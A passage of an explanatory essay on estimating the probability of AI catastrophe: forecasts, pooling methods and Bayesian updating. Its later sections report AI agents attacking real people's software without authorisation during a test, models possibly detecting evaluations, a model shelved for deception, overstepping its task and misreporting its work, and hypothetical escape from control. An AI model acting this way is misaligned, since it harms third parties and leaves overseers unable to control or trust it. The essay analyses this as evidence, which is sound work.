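| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

The 5% in the last row is the probability of a catastrophe, which is different from P(doom). Catastrophe here includes a disaster that killed a billion people but left the rest free, which wouldn't count as doom, and excludes a permanent takeover that killed nobody, which would. The 5% also doesn't show that experts have become more worried since 2022, when AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction, because the two figures measure different outcomes.

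The panel's expectations about AI itself have risen a little. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from mid-2025 and spring 2026 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, with electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. For AI in 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small given how much AI improved in those nine months, but about a quarter of the participants moved by more than a full point, some of them downwards.

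People who work on the danger full time give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the median estimate among 59 people attending a summit on existential risk was a 25% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI as the cause.

### How wording changes small probabilities

The 2022 tournament's organisers also tested how wording affects ordinary people's answers. When they asked college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. They gave another group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". That group's median was nearly a million times lower.

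People asked for a percentage may think of whole numbers between 0 and 100, where "5" feels small. The examples may also have lowered the second group's estimates, since someone who has just read about lightning will look for a similarly small number. The experiment suggests that most of these people had no definite credence until someone asked for it, but it doesn't show which answer is better.

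AI researchers are more used to numbers, and Grace doubts that their 5% is a clumsy way of writing 0.0001%. Someone rounding such a figure to a whole percentage would pick 0% or 1%. Many respondents also answered 10%, 20% or 50%, and it would be odd if only those who answered 5% meant something minuscule. Both are good reasons to take the median literally, but weaker reasons to take any particular answer of 1% literally.

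The institute asked its panelists what share of the panel would eventually say that AI in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, and the average expert said 23%. The first version of the report on the panel's early results presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario would have given the same answer while thinking rapid progress very unlikely. After readers objected, the institute changed the text to match the question.

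### The record on AI progress

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and four of these were about what AI could do. Superforecasters and domain experts had both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. The institute found that, averaged over that result and three test scores, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and domain experts 24.6%.

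If we multiply each group's four probabilities, the domain experts' product is about 65 times the other group's, but this overstates the evidence in their favour because it treats the questions as independent. All four depended largely on whether language models would keep improving quickly, so the evidence is closer to one big surprise than to four.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters where progress was slow. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would be captured from the air, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect a lot of progress in whatever field they study, which helped their forecasts about AI but hurt those about climate technology.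 Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the trend would continue.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a more recent test with a very different group. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do everything people can would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

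| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
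| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

They were good at predicting test scores, for which they had recent trends to extend. They did worse on events outside the laboratory, and in both directions, since revenue reached almost twice the level they forecast, while public concern rose much less than they expected. (Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave a starting value that was already some months old.)

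Expert forecasts still seem to underestimate the pace of AI progress in 2026. In the spring round, the panel's experts expected the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before that round had closed.

In mathematics the gap was larger. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts answered in August and September 2025. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. This doesn't refute the experts, who thought such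 a result more likely than not by 2040. But if they had assumed the same chance each month, their 60% would have implied only about a 7% chance of its happening so soon.

Well-known individuals have more often expected change too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and counted only the one about an Olympiad gold medal as correct. The four misses were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 AI would write 90% of code, be smarter than any human, and join the workforce as agents. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, but most of the misses were about how AI would change work, while the panels' worst underestimates were mostly about what AI could do in a test.

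### Whether accuracy goes with a view of doom

The most accurate forecasters disagree about doom. In the tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk for any danger the institute examined. Among the 421 forecasters of 2025, those who expected machines to match humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

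Nobody can pay a forecaster after human extinction, so the tournament's organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. According to Longterm Wiki, they found that participants who did this well tended to give lower estimates of risk. This is weaker evidence for low risk than it sounds, because predicting other people's answers is a different skill from predicting events.

A rough calculation suggests that the superforecasters' mistakes about the speed of AI don't account for most of the gap between their extinction estimates and those of AI experts, and don't justify raising their estimates a lot. The median superforecaster gave extinction by AI before 2050 a probability of 0.03%, and superforecasters put only a 20% chance on the philosopher Nick Bostrom declaring by then that AGI exists. If all of the risk comes from worlds with AGI, their estimate given AGI is about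 0.15%. Even if they had been certain of AGI by 2050, they would have remained far below the AI experts' 1.1%. Most of the disagreement must be about what happens once such systems exist, and no resolved question has tested that.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* dates this to July 2026 on the institute's own test. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professionals from the forecasting site Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still took the top four places.

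The questions in these contests resolve within months. *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a typical example, which asks how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers now need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions, such as what would follow if some other event happened first.

On 10 September 2026, the institute also collected forecasts from four leading AI models for the same kind of catastrophe its panel had considered, a tenth of humanity dying because of AI. Their median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, which is one and a half to three times the experts' figures. For 2050, the four models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Like human superforecasters, AI systems have a good record on other kinds of question, which may not carry over to this one. The models have also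 learned from much of the same text, including people's published estimates, so their agreement with each other or with the panel is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their forecasts independently.

### How far to move towards people who disagree

The philosopher David Christensen discussed a case in which two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither has any independent reason to think that the other made the mistake, so each should become about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own. The same kind of disagreement arises if someone with a credence of 2% in doom by 2100 learns that another person, just as intelligent and well informed, gives it 20%. If they responded in the same way by averaging their credences, both would arrive at 11%.

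If the friend had said the share was $450, more than the whole bill, it would be reasonable to stop treating that answer as equally likely to be right. Someone can likewise refuse to move towards a P(doom) of 99.5% or zero, provided they can say what is wrong with the reasoning behind it. Finding the number ridiculous isn't enough, since each person probably finds the other's number ridiculous.

It is harder to tell whether two people are equally reliable in the dispute about AI than in the restaurant example, where both friends have a long record of correct sums. People who disagree about doom also tend to disagree about how technology spreads, how competent governments are and how much to trust abstract arguments, so each has some reason to rate the other's judgement lower. The follow-up studies to the tournament found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that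 go well beyond AI. Such differences can justify giving the other person's view less than equal weight, but they hardly justify giving it none, because neither side's worldview has the better record so far. Someone who began at 2% and gave a quarter of the weight to the other person's 20% would move to 6.5%.

Averaging two people's estimates can also be wrong when they have different evidence. If both start at even odds, each might independently find evidence that raises their estimate to 80%. Together, the two pieces of evidence support odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%, which is higher than either person's estimate. This rarely happens with estimates of AI doom, because most people have read the same arguments.

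### Who goes into the field

People who study a danger for a living usually took it seriously before they started. If 1,000 equally thoughtful people looked into AI risk for a month, and 800 of them settled on a P(doom) of 2% and 200 on 30%, their average would be 7.6%. If those at 30% were then ten times as likely to make the subject their career, about 71% of the people who did so would come from the worried group. The average among these experts would be 22%, even though nobody had been dishonest or careless.

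Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this self-selection happens repeatedly. People become AI researchers because they think AI can change the world, worried people join the smaller community that works on safety, and forecasting attracts people who care about existential risk. The gap between the 25% from the summit and the 5% from AI researchers in general is about what one would expect from self-selection, but also what one would expect if people who study the danger carefully discover that it is large. The survey helps a little in choosing between these explanations. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject gave figures that were similar to the others' or somewhat higher, so among ordinary AI researchers, at least, more thought doesn't go with a much higher estimate.

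Selection works in the other direction too. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to help build it, or may resign, as Coxon did. That leaves the companies with a higher proportion of people who think the risk is acceptable, and their jobs and shares give them a reason to keep thinking so. Sceptics outside the field seldom answer surveys about extinction. An outsider should still learn something from the experts' figures, but should treat the difference between 5% and 25% partly as information about who answered.

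### How the pooling rule changes the group's figure

Any single figure for a group depends on the method used to combine its members' answers. Suppose five people put the probability of doom by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%. The table compares three ways of combining these answers and shows what happens when one person gives a more extreme answer.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of the odds |
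|---|---|---|---|
| The five original credences | 19.2% | 5% | 4.8% |
| The lowest changes from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 19.2% | 5% | 1.2% |
| The highest changes from 70% to 99% | 25.0% | 5% | 9.6% |

The mean is sensitive to the highest estimates and barely changes whether a sceptic answers one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean is sensitive to extreme estimates at both ends. The last section's objection to it concerned one person's credence over several possibilities, and does not settle how to pool different people's estimates. The median ignores how extreme any estimate is, so it can hide a large minority. In the 2023 survey the median was 5%, yet between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on each of the three extinction questions.

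Taking the median of everyone's forecasts has worked well for ordinary questions. In the tournament, it improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with a typical individual. Pooling works when people make different mistakes, because those partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct shared mistakes, which Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters of doom may well make. They add that the published medians from 2022 could influence later answers, which would make agreement between rounds less impressive than it looks.

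A larger group of forecasters isn't always more accurate. In the summer contest that Wilson describes, the ten best bots together almost equalled the professionals, while all 274 bots together trailed them by 12 points per question. The organisers could leave out the weak bots because they had results from hundreds of resolved questions. Nobody can sort people who forecast the risk of AI catastrophe this way, so a survey has to count good and bad forecasters alike.

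## How a credence should change as evidence arrives

Someone who has settled on a credence after weighing other people's estimates still has to revise it when new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the revision and also limits what they can expect to believe later. Their credence today must equal the average of the credences they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

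Suppose someone gives doom by 2100 a 20% chance and is waiting for some news. They think there is a 30% chance that the news will be bad, and bad news would raise their credence to 40%. Good news must then lower it to *x*, where

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × *x* = 20%

so *x* is about 11%. To see why, imagine 1,000 equally likely futures, 200 of which end in doom. Bad news arrives in 300 of the 1,000, and 120 of those end in doom. That leaves 80 doomed futures among the other 700, or 11%. Anyone who would stay at 20% after good news has an average of 26%, so they should be at 26% already.

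In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joseph Carlsmith corrects the common misunderstanding that, under this rule, people should never be able to predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election, and is about to open a newspaper with the result, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. They have a 99% chance of going up by one percentage point and a 1% chance of going down by 99, so their expected change is zero.

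### Expecting to be more worried later

Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever a better system came out. That makes sense if the improvement surprised them, but often it hadn't. His example is GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would give doom a 50% chance if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their credence in doom should already be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and hard to picture, so they might guess they would be at only 20% after seeing a scary system, which puts their current credence at 18%. When the system arrives, as they expected, they jump to 50%.

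Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. His 2021 estimate of 5% included a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070, so it implied that he would be about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe once they existed. When he imagined facing machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

Someone who isn't worried now, but is sure they will be more worried in five years, should usually raise their credence now, but not if they have reason to distrust their later self. For example, a person with a phobia of flying knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self about AI, because that person will have seen more. He adds that if people meet a very capable system and find it less frightening than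 they expected, they should take that seriously too.

The averaging rule also means that a credence has at most a 1/*x* chance of ever growing to *x* times its present size. For example, if someone at 1% had a 20% chance of reaching 10%, their average future credence would be at least 2%, when it should be 1%.

This is demanding for very low credences. Carlsmith uses the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's credence in doom, one in five million. Someone who held that credence and moved to 1% after trying GPT-6 would have multiplied it by 50,000, so they should have thought beforehand that such a change had at most one chance in 50,000 of happening. If they had expected GPT-6 to be about as good as it was, its performance can't justify the change. The same limit applies to pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop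 to 99%.

The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for respectable scientists to worry about AI. In September 2026, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the speed of AI development (Green, 2026, *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*). If a sceptic in 2023 thought there was a 20% chance of such a letter, and would have raised their credence to 10% on seeing it, their credence should already have been at least 2% (20% of 10%).

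A person with a low P(doom) can reasonably expect to get more worried in one kind of case, which Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river, and the passenger is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't, a sign after one mile will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passenger, so their credence that they will die is 8%. They will probably see no sign, which will raise that credence to 10%, even though they will probably survive. Someone who thinks very capable AI is likely and probably harmless is in a similar position, as long as nobody can tell how dangerous it is until it arrives. Irving thinks that the most important questions about AI may well be like this, with the answers coming too late to be useful. But the missing sign raises the passenger's credence by only two points, so it couldn't account for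 a jump to 50%.

### The July test of Claude Mythos 5

To apply a likelihood ratio to a real event, we have to estimate how probable the event was under each view before it happened. The pessimistic view here is that AI is on course for doom because developers won't learn to control what training produces, and the optimistic view is that they will learn in time. Suppose someone gives the pessimistic view a 20% probability. The probabilities below are made up because nobody recorded agreed ones beforehand.

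In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set AI agents a cybersecurity exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, which used several models, an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs out of 43 with its Claude Mythos 5, which leaves one such run among the other 79. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the worst case Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, though AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

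How strong this evidence is depends on how much of it one includes.

| What happened | Probability on the pessimistic view | Probability on the optimistic view | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system misbehaved in some test in 2026 | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 20.3% |
| A leading system attacked real people's work during a test | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 29% |
| The same, and newer models then behaved better | 40% | 35% | 1.14 | 22% |

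The first description is too vague, because researchers run so many tests that almost everyone expected some bad behaviour. The third is the best, because people should take into account everything they have learned. But its ratio depends on why the newer models did better, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. One explanation is better training, which optimists would expect. The other is that the newer models detected that they were being tested, which is about as likely on either view and doesn't show how they would behave elsewhere.

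AISI researchers also replayed the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The invalid reasoning might be an honest mistake about what was real, but these attacks are harder to explain that way. Models from other companies gave similar results. It would be reasonable to raise the ratio, perhaps from 1.14 to 1.5, which would raise a credence of 20% to 27%. The replays should not count as a second incident, because they mostly reveal more about the same fault.

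### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than the previous one on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised task and one about reporting what it had done. Yet OpenAI had expected it to be considerably better at working without help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

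This news has two parts, which point in opposite directions. The first is that a more capable model behaved worse than its predecessor. If this had a 60% chance on the pessimistic view and a 40% chance on the optimistic one, the ratio is 1.5. The second is that the company noticed and gave up a launch that was only weeks away. If, once the model had turned out badly, this had a 30% chance on the pessimistic view and a 60% chance on the optimistic one, the ratio is 0.5. The two ratios multiply to 0.75, which lowers a 20% credence in the pessimistic view to 16%. But a pessimist might have expected companies to catch crude deception and miss only the subtle kind. If so, the 30% should be 50%, the combined ratio becomes 1.25, and the credence rises from 20% to 24%.

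The second part is also less reassuring than it looks, because the public could only have heard about a fault that OpenAI had found. If another company had released a model with an undetected fault, there would have been no news.

### Predictions written down beforehand

Both sides can claim an event like this because both choose their probabilities afterwards. A pessimist remembers expecting deceptive models, an optimist remembers expecting companies to test for them, and each feels confirmed. One check is to ask how they would have reacted to the opposite news. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra after perfect test results, and the pessimist would have said that the model had only learned to hide its deception, then neither result could have lowered their credence, so by the averaging rule neither should have raised it. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept observations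 as a reason for concern, but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort. He objects that evidence doesn't work that way.

It's safer to write the probabilities down in advance. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a short post responding to Carlsmith, does this for about a year ahead. It lists what the author expects to happen and how they should change their mind if the predictions are wrong.

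For example, suppose that AISI is going to repeat the July exercise on next year's leading models, in a form that they can't distinguish from real work. The prediction is that fewer than 1% of runs will go beyond what the testers authorised. A pessimist gives this a 40% chance and an optimist 80%. Someone who gives the pessimistic view 20% can work out both results before the test:

- If the models pass, the likelihood ratio is 40/80, and 20% drops to 11%.
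- If they fail, the ratio is 60/20, and 20% rises to 43%.

The chance of a pass is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 80%, or 72%. The average of the two possible updated credences, weighted by the chances of a pass and a fail, is 20%, which matches the starting credence. The pessimist and the optimist may still disagree about whether the models could tell that it was a test, but they can argue about that before anyone knows which side it will help.

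The same reasoning applies to periods when nothing goes wrong. The Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* considers warnings that sending a new type of weapon to Ukraine might provoke Russia into using a nuclear one. Suppose that each new type of weapon has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack on one theory and no chance on another, and that a person starts out thinking the two theories equally likely. After three new weapons and no nuclear attack, their credence in the first theory should drop only from 50% to 48.5%. Similarly, three new generations of AI without a catastrophe are very weak evidence against the claim that each was a little dangerous, though they are strong evidence against a prediction that the next one would probably kill everyone.

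### What would move sceptics and worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find predictions of this kind in its 2024 study of 22 people. The sceptics gave an existential catastrophe by 2100 a 0.12% chance, and the worried experts gave it 20%. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, all without human help. On average, the participants' answers implied that settling this question would narrow the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of 20.

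Both groups can expect the gap to narrow, even though neither can expect its own average to move, because they disagree about how likely the finding is. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the worried experts give the finding a 40% chance, and that their average would go to 26% if it happened and 16% if it didn't. The sceptics give it a 5% chance, and their average would go to 1% or 0.07%. Each group then expects its own average to stay the same, at 20% for the worried experts and about 0.12% for the sceptics. But the sceptics think the finding is unlikely, so they expect the worried experts' average to fall to about 16.5%. The worried experts think it is more likely, so they expect the sceptics' average to rise to about 0.4%, more than three times its present level.

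One point out of 20 is still very little for a question that participants chose because it would matter. Most of their disagreement must be about things that nobody will learn by 2030. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, a result that 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also highlights. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance, and the median worried expert 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. This question covers more outcomes than the one about 2100, so the two can't be compared directly. But the answers suggest that many sceptics doubt that the danger will come soon more than they doubt that it exists, and that they would have to raise their estimates for 2100 a lot if they became convinced that centuries of AI progress would happen in a few decades.

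### Gowers, Patel and Erdil

Timothy Gowers changed his mind mainly by looking at arguments he had avoided. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which nobody ever released. His main argument was that AI would have to want to kill people, and he doubted that it had wants. In October 2026 Gowers called this a "layer-1" argument, the sort of thing that comes to mind when people first consider the subject and that has well-known answers. (A chess engine reliably takes its opponent's pieces, whether or not it wants anything.)

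Gowers looked again at the danger from AI because the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and asked him to advise a new institute. Gowers then read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* within 24 hours and thought it was better than he had expected. He now wants people to take the danger seriously, but he gives no probability and says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

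Bayes' rule doesn't describe this kind of change well, because it assumes that a person already knows what each hypothesis implies. Yudkowsky had been making many of these arguments for years before Gowers studied them. In such cases, Carlsmith advises saying "oops" and moving to the better estimate at once, even if the old credence implied that so large a change was very unlikely. Gowers also admits that he had resisted reading about the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities it might give him. Anyone who avoids evidence for that reason will have too low a credence, however carefully they treat the evidence they do see.

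Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. That speed was surprising given his earlier view, so a large revision makes sense. But he revised his view of when such systems will arrive, not of what happens afterwards.

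Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. In such an explosion, AI would improve AI so quickly that it became better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's 20% has a deadline, so we can work out how it should fall as time passes without an explosion. If the probability is spread evenly over the 25 months to the end of 2028, a year without an explosion should lower it to about 11.5%. Suppose someone accepts the 20% and gives doom a 40% chance if there is an explosion by the end of 2028 and 5% if there isn't. Their credence in doom is 12% now, and it should fall to 5% at the start of 2029 if there has been no explosion. If they already know that they would still say 12% in that case, one of their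 numbers is wrong.

### A credence written out in full

A person who had followed the evidence up to December 2026 might write down this credence. Another careful person could choose different numbers.

- Event: AI causes human extinction, or humanity permanently loses the power to decide its own future because of AI. Deliberate misuse counts, but a disaster from which people recover does not.
- Date: by the end of 2050.
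- Credence: 13%.
- Range: 8% to 21%.

They give an 85% chance that AI will surpass people at nearly everything early enough to cause doom by 2050, because progress has matched or beaten its trend for years, though it could still level off or governments could stop it. They treat the chance of doom without such AI as negligible. If such AI arrives, the outcome depends mostly on how hard it is to control, and they get a range for the chance of doom by varying the weights on three levels of difficulty.

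| Difficulty of controlling AI | Chance of doom at this level | Main weights | Hopeful weights | Gloomy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 45% | 60% | 25% |
| Fairly hard | 15% | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| Extremely hard | 60% | 15% | 5% | 30% |
| Doom by 2050, after multiplying by 85% | | 13% | 8% | 21% |

The 45% reflects trained systems' usual success at picking up what people mean. The 40% reflects the events of 2026, when leading models went beyond their instructions but testers noticed. The 15% reflects the lack of a tested theory of what goals training produces. Even at that level of difficulty, the estimate goes no higher than 60%, since people might recognise the danger and hold back.

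They also write down what they expect to learn by the end of 2028, and what they will believe in each case.

| By the end of 2028 | Chance | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes its developer's control outside a test and resists attempts to stop it for more than a week | 10% | 30% |
| That doesn't happen, and independent testers can reliably find hidden goals that other researchers have planted in leading models | 25% | 6% |
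| Neither | 65% | 13% |

The average of the last column, weighted by the chances, is 13%. If an actual escape and success at finding planted goals both happened, the first row would apply, because the escape would matter more.
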